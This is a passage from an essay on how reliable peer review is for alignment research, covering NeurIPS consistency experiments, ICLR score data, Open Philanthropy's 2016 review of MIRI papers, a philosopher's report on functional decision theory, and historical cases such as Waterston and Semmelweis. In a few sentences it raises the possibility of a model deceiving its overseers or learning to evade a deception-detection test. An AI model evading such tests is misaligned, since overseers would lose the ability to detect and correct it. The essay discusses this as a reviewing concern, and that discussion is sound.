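The model probably also overestimates how reliable reviewers are. If three reviewers formed their opinions independently, averaging their scores would cancel much of the personal part, and the correlation between two committees' averages should be 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers come to share an opinion when they discuss a paper, and the model's estimate of the paper's quality then includes that shared opinion.

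Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with citations. They found no significant correlation among the 414 accepted papers (0.05) and a weak but significant one among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than at choosing among good ones.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the contrast. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and this narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. Cortes and Lawrence also couldn't find 584 of the rejected papers, which may have been weaker than those they found.

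Citations are a poor measure of quality. They depend on how many people work on a topic and how well those people know the author, and they don't reflect a paper's use in industry or policy. The paper on Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has publicly said that the other's results were not reproducible.

Some papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 went on to receive thousands of citations, and the most cited of them has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence keep the titles confidential. In 2021, ICLR rejected a paper on Distributed Shampoo, a method for training neural networks, according to a post by one of the method's developers cited in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025).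 The method later won AlgoPerf, a competition between training methods. The win shows that the method was valuable, but the reviewers may have had good reasons to object to the paper as it then stood.

Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. It may even be better for reviewers to make different mistakes than the same ones. Suppose a good paper has an even chance of acceptance at each conference, independently of earlier decisions. Its chance of being accepted within three submissions is 87.5%, so random rejection mostly delays the author. But if reviewers everywhere misunderstand the paper in the same way, submitting it again won't help, and the shared misunderstanding can keep an entire line of research out of the literature.

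### Evidence from recent conferences

NeurIPS has not published a third experiment of this kind. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026), an independent researcher, counts only the 2014 and 2021 experiments as direct measurements and tries to estimate the same quantity from public ICLR records. Huang used 134,912 reviews of papers submitted to the 2017 to 2025 conferences. The method separates each paper's quality from the noise in its scores, estimates from past decisions how scores lead to acceptance, and then simulates two committees for every paper.

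The simulated committees disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, close to the NeurIPS results. Huang found no reliable trend, even though submissions had grown about 24-fold. The method somewhat underestimates disagreement. In a test against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9%, but the true figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%. Huang describes the main estimates as exploratory.

Individual reviewers agree less than these figures might suggest. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares pairs of papers from the same conference, mostly in machine learning and related fields. The paper rated higher in one set of scores was also rated higher in a second set 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the disagreement arises because some reviewers are stricter than others, and the two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers.

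Discussion brings reviewers' scores slightly closer together. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compares scores at ICLR 2024 and 2025 before and after authors replied. Reviewers left 81% of the scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025, and nearly all the changes were increases. The average gap between reviewers' scores for the same paper shrank by 9% to 10%.

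These small changes could still determine whether a paper was accepted. Nearly 20% of the papers initially ranked in the top 30% dropped out of it after the replies. ICLR accepted roughly 30% of papers in those years, so the discussion probably affected many decisions.

A higher score doesn't always mean that the authors persuaded the reviewer. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) says that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private. Kargaran and colleagues also had no comparison group of reviewers who couldn't see one another's scores, so they can't separate the effect of good replies from pressure to agree.

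Journals have reliability problems too, although the best-known evidence is old. As *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts, Peters and Ceci (1982) took twelve published psychology articles, replaced the authors' prestigious institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted them to the journals that had printed them. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for serious methodological flaws. Because Peters and Ceci changed the institutions, their study can't separate inconsistency from bias against unknown authors.

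### Errors that reviewers miss

One way to test reviewers is to plant known errors in a manuscript and count how many they find. This is a better test than comparing two committees' decisions, which can't reveal an error that both committees overlook. Godlee (1998) and Schroter (2008) led studies of this kind in medicine. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, reviewed the wider evidence in 2006 and concluded that peer review was poor at detecting error or fraud. Alignment reviewers may have the same weakness, but medical reviewers mostly check clinical studies, so their record can't show how often a machine learning reviewer would miss a faulty proof or a badly chosen comparison. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants errors in machine learning papers, but it tests AI reviewers on them. Giving the same papers to human reviewers would help show how often they miss such errors.

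For now, most of the evidence on false acceptances in machine learning consists of individual cases. Schaeffer and colleagues collect several, including papers that conferences had singled out for awards:

- One of the outstanding papers at ICML 2022, another large machine learning conference, claimed that training on a condensed version of a dataset protects the privacy of the people in it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and that one of the proofs assumed something stronger than its conclusion.
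- An outstanding paper at ICML 2023 presented a training method that needs no manual choice of step size. Francesco Orabona replied that its main contribution was eight years old.
- A 2020 OpenAI paper on learning to summarise from human feedback gave an incorrect formula that later alignment studies used.

When a model writes *n* answers and a second model picks the best, the OpenAI formula gives an upper limit on the distance between the picked answers and the model's ordinary ones, not the exact distance it was meant to give. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of ten changes nothing and the true distance is zero, yet the formula gives a positive number. Researchers used the formula to study what happens when a system is optimised too hard for an imperfect measure of human preferences. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the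 correction changes those results.

These cases show that serious errors get through, but not how often. Schaeffer and colleagues chose them to support a proposal, and three of their five main examples rely on critiques they wrote themselves. Some of the disputes are also about assumptions rather than mistakes. For instance, several papers predicted that AI models would deteriorate when trained on the output of earlier models. Critics, some of whom also wrote the proposal, replied that this happens if each model is trained only on its predecessor's output, but that models deteriorate little or not at all when the training data still includes real data.

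### The proposal for a refutations track

Journals can print corrections or force retractions, but Schaeffer and colleagues say machine learning conferences generally can't. They say critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where few readers of the original paper will see their critiques. They want conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewing standards. Reviewers would check that a critique is rigorous and addresses one of the paper's central claims, the original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper.

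Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reviewers are often indifferent to whether an earlier paper was right and occasionally have ties to its authors, though they admit they have only anecdotes to support this. They are responding to the objection that conferences already publish important refutations among their ordinary papers.

Others might worry that the track would encourage petty or hostile criticism, or that the refutations themselves would be wrong. The second has already happened at least once, when the critics of a proposed defence against attacks on image classifiers found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Letting the original authors respond should catch some of these errors, but judging a dispute takes at least as much expertise as judging the first paper, and conferences are already short of that expertise.

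NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers. The closest NeurIPS has come to adopting the proposal is an experimental track for reproducibility studies, which its *MLRC 2026* announces for the December 2026 conference. The track takes over the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which since 2018 has invited researchers to repeat published work. A study must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (NeurIPS, 2026).

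This is narrower than what Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. A reproducibility study of the paper on detecting deception could show that its method fails when another team runs it. But if the method works as reported only because the model's deceptive answers happen to be longer than its honest ones, a critic would need to challenge the paper's interpretation of the result. The proposed track would explicitly invite that kind of critique.

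### Consequences for the four views

Conference committees do much better than chance, but acceptance is weak evidence of quality because a second committee would reject half of the papers that the first accepted. This weakens the argument that academic peer review gives research credibility, which depends on outsiders treating acceptance as a mark of quality. Rejection is weak evidence too. An official deciding whether to rely on an alignment result would learn more from the reviews, or from a successful replication, than from the conference's decision.

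Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the Alignment Forum, so none of this shows that forums judge research more reliably. The forum could try one by showing the same new posts to two separate groups of members and hiding each group's votes from the other.

The Alignment Journal could make more consistent decisions than conferences if much of the disagreement comes from reviewers who don't know the subject. It will improve less if experts disagree because they value different things. The NeurIPS data can't separate these causes. The Journal would also have trouble measuring its own consistency. If it sent 40 papers to two sets of reviewers and they disagreed on ten, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 38%.

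These results support looser filters more than the alternatives, though the support is limited. The experiments give a good reason not to make conferences stricter, and some reason to reject only clearly poor papers, since reviewers seem to recognise those best. But they don't show that accepting more papers would make reviewers' choices any better, and they don't estimate how much harm the extra bad papers would do.

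The results of the NeurIPS experiments don't separate alignment papers from the rest, and both committees came from the same pool of machine learning researchers. If most of that pool misunderstood a paper about how a future system might deceive its overseers, both committees would probably reject it, and their shared mistake would count as agreement.

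## Who is competent to judge alignment work

Reviewers from different backgrounds who read the same paper might notice misunderstandings that two similar committees would share. Open Philanthropy arranged a comparison of this kind in 2016, when deciding how much to give MIRI.

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to assess because the institute worked outside academia on problems that often belonged to no academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to judge them. The foundation asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. It recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, along with four of its own technical advisers, all of whom worked on AI safety: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei.

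Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five reviews by outsiders and four by advisers. Nate Soares, MIRI's director at the time, answered many of the criticisms in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) and published the predictions he had made before the reviews began.

The foundation mainly asked outsiders whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the theory of reasoning. It asked advisers how much the results advanced MIRI's research agenda and whether such work would reduce the risks from AI. Some of the differences between the two groups' reviews therefore come from the questions rather than the reviewers' abilities.

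### A program that approves its successors

The first paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about software that may replace itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must be able to approve its own successor in the same way. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a consistent logical system that can express arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The program therefore can't simply prove that everything its successor proves will be true.

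In Fallenstein and Kumar's solution, a program with *n* levels of trust can approve a successor with *n* − 1 levels, which can approve one with *n* − 2. Each level requires assuming that one more enormous infinite set exists. If assuming *n* of these sets is enough to prove a statement inside the system, the program may accept the statement as true by assuming *n* + 1. The paper implements this in HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs.

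Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding reviewers for this paper and got only one outsider. This reviewer thought the paper presented the first system to support a tower of any height within a general-purpose logic, and estimated that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noticed that the paper described a proof system inside HOL, but that its authors apparently hadn't built a working proof checker there, which a self-updating program would need. Non-experts might easily miss this omission. The authors also hadn't tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

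Neither adviser felt well qualified to judge the paper's technical quality. They focused on whether the problem mattered. Both doubted that it did, because they expected future AI systems to reason mostly with heuristics or probabilities instead of formal proofs. One still rated the work about as promising as other safety research. The other rated it lower and suggested easier solutions, such as letting a program replace one component at a time.

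Soares replied that MIRI had tried the component approach and found that it didn't help. He agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. But he argued that if a method can't handle self-reference, a heuristic that approximates the method probably won't handle self-reference well either.

That disagreement was about what future AI systems would be like and what people would need to know to make them safe, so no expert in HOL could have settled it. The most capable systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, much as the advisers expected. That supports their forecast but doesn't show whether a better theory of self-reference would make these systems safer.

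### Probabilities for statements nobody has proved

Someone who hasn't calculated the 10^100th digit of π should presumably give a probability of about 1/10 that it is a 7. But standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because mathematics already determines the digit. MIRI's paper "Inductive Coherence" tries to give a principled account of this kind of uncertainty.

No program can exactly compute a consistent set of probabilities for every statement of arithmetic. The paper instead defines a program *M*(*n*, *f*) that gives a provisional probability for the statement *f* at stage *n*. This probability approaches a final value as *n* grows. The paper also sets conditions on the provisional probabilities of logically related statements.

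The first outside reviewer thought the theorems were correct but not very useful. A person who has to act at stage 1,000 needs to know how close the provisional probability is to the final one, and the reviewer suspected that no general method could determine this. The program could give a statement a probability of 0.9 at stage 1,000 and 0.02 at stage 1,000,000 without violating the guarantee, which only concerns what happens eventually.

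The program is also extremely slow because its running time grows doubly exponentially. If stage *n* takes 2^(2^*n*) steps, stage 5 takes about 4 billion steps and stage 6 about 18 billion billion. Soares answered that MIRI wasn't looking for a practical algorithm. Earlier theories of ideal reasoning described methods that no computer could carry out, so he considered even an impractically slow program progress.

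The second outsider wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods didn't. Soares accepted that the lack of examples was a weakness. Both outsiders also named earlier research that the paper should have discussed, but not the same research.

An adviser objected to the same long-run guarantee, but on safety grounds. The guarantee allows a system to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The adviser concluded that such a system could be dangerous, while a weaker one that recognised its own uncertainty could be safe, but admitted it was "very possible" they had misunderstood the result. Neither outsider raised this concern, though the foundation hadn't asked them about safety.

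The adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, which corrects a common training method's tendency to overestimate future rewards. Soares agreed that this was good research but expected other machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. His answer is about who should do the research. That is a reasonable question for a funder, but it has little bearing on whether a journal should publish the paper.

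Some comments concerned only style or taste, and the reviewers disagreed on these. The first outsider found the paper clear, the second said it could be clearer, and the adviser thought it much better written than the average conference submission. The first outsider also wrote that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer based this judgement of their whole approach partly on a quick look at two or three other papers, and advised readers to treat it with great caution.

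### The gap in a proof

The third paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", received the most serious technical criticism. It considers a forecaster who predicts the results of computations and learns each result only when the computation finishes. Later computations may take longer and longer. For instance, if result *n* arrives after a delay of e^*n* steps, the forecaster has seen only 13 results by step 1,000,000.

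The forecaster can consult a collection of prediction methods but doesn't know which is best. The paper shows that under such delays no procedure can always keep up with the best method. It also presents an algorithm that eventually predicts as well as an optimal method, if the collection contains one and the penalty for wrong predictions has a certain mathematical form.

The first outside reviewer, who knew the research on learning with delayed feedback, found several problems in the proof. Two of them are easy to explain without the full mathematics:

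- The proof compares prediction methods on a selected sequence of past results, and it needs each comparison to be fair given what came before. But the sequence's length may depend on later results. Suppose a casino closes a table after the first loss. Anyone who knows that the table will still be open for the next bet also knows that the current bet wins, so the current bet isn't fair given that information.
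- The proof takes an inequality that holds for any number fixed in advance and applies it to a number that depends on the data. For example, the chance that a random total reaches 100 may be small, but the total is certain to reach a threshold that someone sets equal to the total itself.

The reviewer concluded that the proof didn't establish the main result, but suspected that someone could repair it with considerable effort. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". His co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications, which MIRI added to the paper. Soares says these clarifications confirm that the comparisons depend only on earlier observations and that the sequence has another property the reviewer had questioned. He doesn't discuss the second problem, for which the reviewer had suggested a fix.

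Soares had said he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. MIRI therefore learned something unexpected from this review, even though the reviewer didn't show that the theorem was false. The second outsider also complained of loose arguments but didn't identify these gaps. The adviser who reviewed the paper called its technical quality reasonable.

The table sorts the main objections by what they were about.

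| Objection | Reviewer | Subject | Soares's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main proof has gaps | First outsider | Correctness | Accepted; Taylor supplied clarifications |
| A standard method might work as well | First outsider | Technical choice | It fails on an example in the paper |
| The paper reinvents an existing framework with confusing notation | First outsider | Literature and style | The notation was needlessly unusual, but some differences matter |
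| The algorithm is impractical and adds little | Second outsider | Significance | Agreed that the result was small |
| The result is easy once an optimal method is assumed | Adviser | Difficulty | The unusual kind of guarantee was the goal |

Soares had the better argument about the standard method, which gives each predictor a weight that shrinks exponentially with its past losses. This method can fail when results arrive in batches, as a simplified version of the paper's example shows. In it, a separate fair coin toss determines all the results in each batch. The forecaster sees the results only when the batch ends, and the batches contain 1, 10, 100 and then 1,000 results.

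One prediction method always says heads, another always says tails, and a third, cautious method gives each a probability of one half. Loss is the square of the error. If all 100 results in the third batch are heads, the heads method has no loss on that batch, while the cautious method loses 0.25 on each result, or 25 in total. Even if the first two batches were all tails, the heads method's total loss is now 16.75 lower than the cautious method's. With weights of e^(−loss), the heads method gets almost 19 million times as much weight as the cautious one.

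The forecaster starts the fourth batch almost certain of heads. It loses nearly 1,000 points if the coin lands tails, so its expected loss on that batch is about 500, compared with 250 for the cautious method. An expert in the subfield had proposed a method that fails in exactly the setting the authors cared about. The authors could have avoided the question by explaining this failure more clearly in the paper.

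The two outsiders also contradicted each other about earlier research. The second knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. The first pointed to a 2013 paper whose main theorem covers them if they grow slowly enough, and said that MIRI's paper had described it incorrectly. The first also thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write a correct proof, while the second thought a competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two. A reviewer can be a professor in the right department and still not know the specific literature.

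### Why one review changed the funder's assessment

After a day-long meeting with its advisers, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on this agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI. Open Philanthropy compared the results it reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead.

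MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Before the reviews, Soares put the chance that an outsider would call a paper "good" at 8% for the one on delays, 20% for the one on probabilities, and 10% for the one on HOL.

If MIRI was right about this, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence of a lack of progress. Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that a group has made progress, and expects lukewarm reviews 80% of the time if it has and 90% of the time if it hasn't. Lukewarm reviews should then lower the funder's estimate only from 50% to 47%. But a group that had made no progress could give the same warning, so the funder would still need other evidence.

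Soares agreed that neither the paper on probabilities nor the one on delays was especially compelling alone. The first shows how to respect logical relations between statements, for instance by ensuring that the probabilities of claims known to be incompatible never add up to more than 1. The second shows how to learn from patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of π's digits so far. MIRI was interested in the pair because the simplest ways of doing these two things conflicted.

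Attempts to combine them led to "logical induction", a more general theory of how to reason about unproved mathematical statements. It was among the five results MIRI submitted, but no outsider reviewed it because MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Instead, Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the foundation, heard a presentation on it. The outsiders may therefore have judged the individual papers correctly without learning much about where the research was leading.

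The following year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. Both the machine learning community and at least one of the foundation's close advisers considered this researcher outstanding. The foundation had not previously found anyone comparably qualified who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

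The review explains only part of the increase in the foundation's funding for MIRI. It persuaded the foundation only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, and most of the foundation's advisers remained sceptical. The foundation had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

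The foundation in effect applied a champion rule, and its requirements for the champion were sensible, because someone who understands the mathematics but has no interest in safety may dismiss the purpose of the work, and someone who shares the purpose may overlook mathematical errors. But a funder who asks enough people will probably find an enthusiast even for poor research, and the foundation doesn't say how many people it asked.

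### A philosopher's report on functional decision theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed "Functional Decision Theory", a paper by Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, for a journal and later published his report. Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he doesn't normally publish his reports, but made an exception because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to show why their theory had trouble gaining support among philosophers.

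The dispute concerns cases in which someone can predict your choice. Suppose there are two transparent boxes. The first contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the second if she expected you to take only the second box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Under causal decision theory, a leading theory of rational choice, you should take both, because your choice can't change what the boxes contain and the first adds $1,000.

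Under functional decision theory, you instead consider what would have happened if the theory itself had recommended each option, including how that would have affected the predictor. If it had recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left the second empty. The theory therefore recommends taking one box, even if you can see that both contain money.

Which theory does better depends on how one measures success. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, people who take one box receive an average of *p* × $1,000,000, and people who take both receive an average of (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box therefore pays more on average whenever *p* is above 50.05%. But once the predictor has filled the boxes, taking both always pays $1,000 more than taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasised the comparison of averages, while Schwarz preferred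 the comparison made after the boxes are filled.

Schwarz calls some of the theory's recommendations "insane", but he didn't count that against the paper. He says he is rarely convinced by arguments in published papers, and that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. He asked whether the paper made a significant point, was clear, described its place in the literature correctly and supported its claims, and he thought it met only the first of these standards.

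His most serious criticisms concerned definitions and mathematics. The paper sometimes considered what would happen if the agent took an action and sometimes what would happen if functional decision theory recommended it, and the two can differ. In a blackmail case, the theory recommends refusing to pay because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. It therefore gives weight to situations in which the agent receives no demand and has nothing to refuse.

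The second question also requires the agent to imagine a mathematical function giving an output it doesn't give. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the agent could conclude that if the theory recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty, and also that it would contain $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares had identified the lack of a method for such reasoning as the main open problem, but Schwarz thought they still said too little about it. He also thought they had claimed that an existing theorem would carry over to their theory when the theorem's conditions apparently didn't hold.

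Other complaints required knowledge of the philosophical literature. The paper didn't mention two similar proposals, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. It attributed to causal decision theorists a claim about impossible situations that Schwarz thought wasn't part of the major versions of their theory. It also treated certain cases as clear failures of the rival theories, although defenders of those theories disagreed.

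Schwarz recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds, and noted that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

Readers who defended functional decision theory mostly answered Schwarz's philosophical disagreement with it instead of his complaints about the paper. One argued that the situations in which the theory does worse can't occur if the predictor never makes mistakes. Schwarz replied that he had assumed a reliable but fallible predictor. Another wrote on LessWrong that a person facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical version of themselves, whom the blackmailer imagines when deciding whether to make the threat. Schwarz said he could see what this probably meant but found no argument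 that it mattered to rational choice.

In a comment on *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, the forum's link to Schwarz's report, one reader declined to answer on Schwarz's blog, citing Schwarz's "confusion about the theory". Readers may have been right that Schwarz misunderstood parts of the theory. But even if functional decision theory is correct, the paper could still have used inconsistent definitions and left out similar proposals.

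*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented functional decision theory in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Philosophy* as a solution to problems with both of its main rivals. This supports Schwarz's view that philosophy journals would publish the theory if the paper were good enough. But this was a different paper, probably with different reviewers, and one of its co-authors, Benjamin Levinstein, is a philosopher. The two outcomes aren't enough to tell how much each difference mattered.

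### Knowledge and independence

When people call a reviewer an outsider, they often combine how much the reviewer knows about the subject with how close their ties to the authors are. The reviewer who found the gaps in MIRI's proof was useful mainly because they knew the mathematics of delayed feedback. Schwarz was useful because he knew decision theory. Being independent wouldn't have helped either of them find these faults without that knowledge.

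The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, criticised functional decision theory despite his sympathy with its developers' community. He wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* for LessWrong and described it as "pretty negative", while emphasising his respect for the developers. He also said the critique was sloppier than a philosophy paper and that he probably wouldn't have time to answer comments. So a forum can attract a qualified critic, but it can't require that critic to meet a journal's standard or reply to comments.

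Among Open Philanthropy's advisers, Christiano had thought about the relevant problems the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The foundation suggested that his deeper understanding might explain his optimism. But he may also have been collaborating with MIRI on earlier papers, a possible conflict that the foundation tried to limit by choosing recent ones. His optimism could therefore have come from his knowledge, his connection to MIRI, or both.

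Another adviser's review shows how hard it is to avoid such connections. Asked for better approaches than the one in MIRI's paper on delays, the reviewer listed work by a handful of researchers, including Christiano and Steinhardt, who were both among the four advisers. The reviewer acknowledged that the list was very biased. The recommendations may still be right, but a funder should want someone without a stake in them to compare the alternatives.

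Discussion gave the advisers information they might not have found alone. After talking to other reviewers, the same adviser added a new reason why MIRI's topic might matter. A very flexible model may be able to represent the truth but take too much computing power to use exactly, so researchers need to know how inaccurate an approximation might be. The adviser still doubted that the paper contributed much to solving this problem. Such discussions can correct a misunderstanding of a paper's purpose if someone involved already understands it.

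The cases suggest dividing the work between reviewers. For the paper on detecting deception, an editor could ask a specialist in the statistical method to check whether the test measures what the authors say it does. An alignment researcher could consider whether a model might learn to evade the test. The editor would still have to decide whether the risk of evasion is a reason to reject the paper or only a limitation that readers should know about.

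This division fits the Alignment Journal's plan to recruit reviewers from both alignment and neighbouring disciplines. Academic peer review also has a clear advantage in checking mathematics and references, as long as editors find reviewers who know the exact subject. The academic reviewers said less about whether the research would make AI safer, and the advisers' judgements on that question depended on forecasts that nobody could yet test.

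### What a fair comparison would require

These are selected cases from a narrow part of the field. All the papers were theoretical and had authors from MIRI. The institute chose the results it sent to Open Philanthropy, which had asked for recent papers and favoured newer staff. Schwarz published his report because of who the authors were. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often outsiders or insiders make mistakes. They are also little guide to experiments on language models, where faults are more likely to be in the data, code or measurement than in a proof.

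A fair comparison would begin with a random sample of alignment research from a fixed period. The sample should include theory, experiments and conceptual arguments, drawn from rejected papers and forum posts as well as published work. Otherwise it would leave out much of the work that reviewers misjudged.

Each piece should then go to several kinds of reviewer:

- specialists in its methods who don't work on alignment
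- alignment researchers with no ties to the authors
- alignment researchers who have worked with the authors or share their funders.

All reviewers should answer the same questions, which Open Philanthropy's reviewers did not do. They should record errors separately from doubts about importance, and a different panel should check the alleged errors after the authors respond. Judging importance would take longer, because the panel would have to wait to see whether later researchers used the work and whether its assumptions were right.

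The study would need a fairly large sample. Suppose one kind of reviewer finds a real error in 20% of papers and another in 40%. If each kind reviewed a separate set of papers, the study would need about 80 papers per set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Having both kinds read the same papers could reduce that number. But the organisers would still have to find dozens of willing specialists, and Open Philanthropy struggled to find more than one for the paper on HOL.

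## Valid work that was dismissed, and why

A panel that judged the importance of alignment papers might wait decades to learn whether it was right. For some older work in other sciences, historians can already compare the early verdict with the later one. In each of the six cases below, experts dismissed an idea for a different main reason and later accepted it. The cases can't show how often experts dismiss good work, since people remember them only because the ideas succeeded.

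Peer review played a part in only some dismissals of valid work. Most journals didn't routinely consult outside reviewers until after the Second World War, though the Royal Society of London did so earlier. *Nature* made outside review a requirement only in 1973. The doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and the meteorologist Alfred Wegener were able to publish without being stopped by reviewers, but their professions didn't believe their claims.

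### Waterston's theory of gases

In 1845 John James Waterston, a Scot who taught naval cadets in Bombay, sent the Royal Society a paper that treated a gas as a swarm of tiny elastic particles. In his theory, pressure comes from the particles hitting the container's walls, and temperature depends on a particle's mass times the square of its speed. Two gases at the same temperature therefore have the same average value of mass × speed². An oxygen molecule is 16 times as heavy as a hydrogen molecule, so hydrogen molecules move four times as fast. This was the first statement of part of the equipartition theorem, now a basic result in physics.

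In *Every cloud*, Bushell (2023) describes how the Society handled the paper. Only Fellows, its elected members, could present work, so Waterston's former superior Francis Beaufort presented it for him. Two other Fellows then reviewed it. Baden Powell, a professor of geometry, praised the mathematics but found the basic principle hard to accept. The astronomer John Lubbock called the paper "nothing but nonsense, unfit even for reading before the Society". The archive entry for *Referee's report by John William Lubbock* dates it to 9 May 1846, two months after the paper was read to the Society.

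The Society printed only a short abstract. Waterston hadn't kept a copy of the manuscript, but the Society refused to return it and offered him a copy at his own expense. He circulated a twelve-page outline and mentioned the theory in later papers, with little effect. Lord Rayleigh, the Society's secretary, found the manuscript in 1891 and published it the next year. In his introduction to *On the Physics of Media*, Rayleigh complained that nobody could have learned from the abstract what the paper contained.

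The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Waterston, John James* (2008) puts the loss to physics at ten or fifteen years, rather than the half century people often cite, because Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell successfully developed much the same theory from the 1850s. The loss to Waterston was far greater, since he died in 1883 without any recognition for the theory.

The reviewers had some excuse. Many scientists still doubted that atoms existed, and the paper contained at least one error. A gas needs more heat to warm up when it is free to expand than when its volume is fixed. For a gas of single atoms, the ratio of the two amounts should be 5/3, but Waterston mistakenly calculated 4/3. But by 1845 many scientists already accepted that heat and mechanical energy were related, which was the physical basis of his theory. Powell gave an objection that an author could try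 to answer, but Lubbock did not.

Twenty years later, another of the Society's reviewers recommended a similar paper even though he thought its conclusion was wrong. In *Referee's report by William Thomson, 1st Baron Kelvin* (1866), Thomson advised the Society to publish Maxwell's work on gases and suggested that Maxwell warn readers about the conclusion. By then the theory had more support and Maxwell was famous, so the comparison can't show how much Waterston's obscurity hurt him.

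Rayleigh was reluctant to blame the Society. He thought an unknown author should take highly speculative work elsewhere, or first earn a reputation with modest papers whose value was easy to judge. That may be good career advice, but Waterston had already published several papers. It also leaves the author to make up for a weakness in the reviewers, who should be able to judge a paper without knowing who wrote it.

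### Semmelweis and childbed fever

In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Medical students trained in the First Clinic and also dissected corpses, while midwives trained in the Second and did not. Women went to one clinic or the other depending on the day they arrived, so the two groups should have been similar. Yet far more women died of childbed fever in the First Clinic, where the death rate was above 7% for 1840 to 1846.

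Semmelweis, an assistant there, concluded that students were carrying decaying matter on their hands from the corpses. In the late spring of 1847 he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate was 3.0% for the rest of that year and 1.3% in 1848, about the same as in the Second Clinic.

Semmelweis's critics had a serious objection, although in the conventional story, which the Linda Hall Library repeats but doesn't endorse, he tried to convince other doctors and nobody listened. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, show that his friend Ferdinand von Hebra claimed in the first published report, an editorial, that mortality had fallen from 18% to 2.45%. Hebra's starting figure came from April and May 1847 alone. In each of the three months before that, mortality had been below 4% without chlorine.

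Mortality had always fluctuated. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) reports that the monthly rate ranged from 0.74% to 22.55% in 1841. Mortality also rose again in the autumn of 1847, despite the washing. In October the staff examined a woman with an infected cancer of the uterus, and eleven of the next twelve women they examined caught the fever. Semmelweis realised that living patients could spread infection too, and told staff to wash before every examination. But his superior, Johann Klein, and Professor Levy in Copenhagen both thought the overall improvement might be chance.

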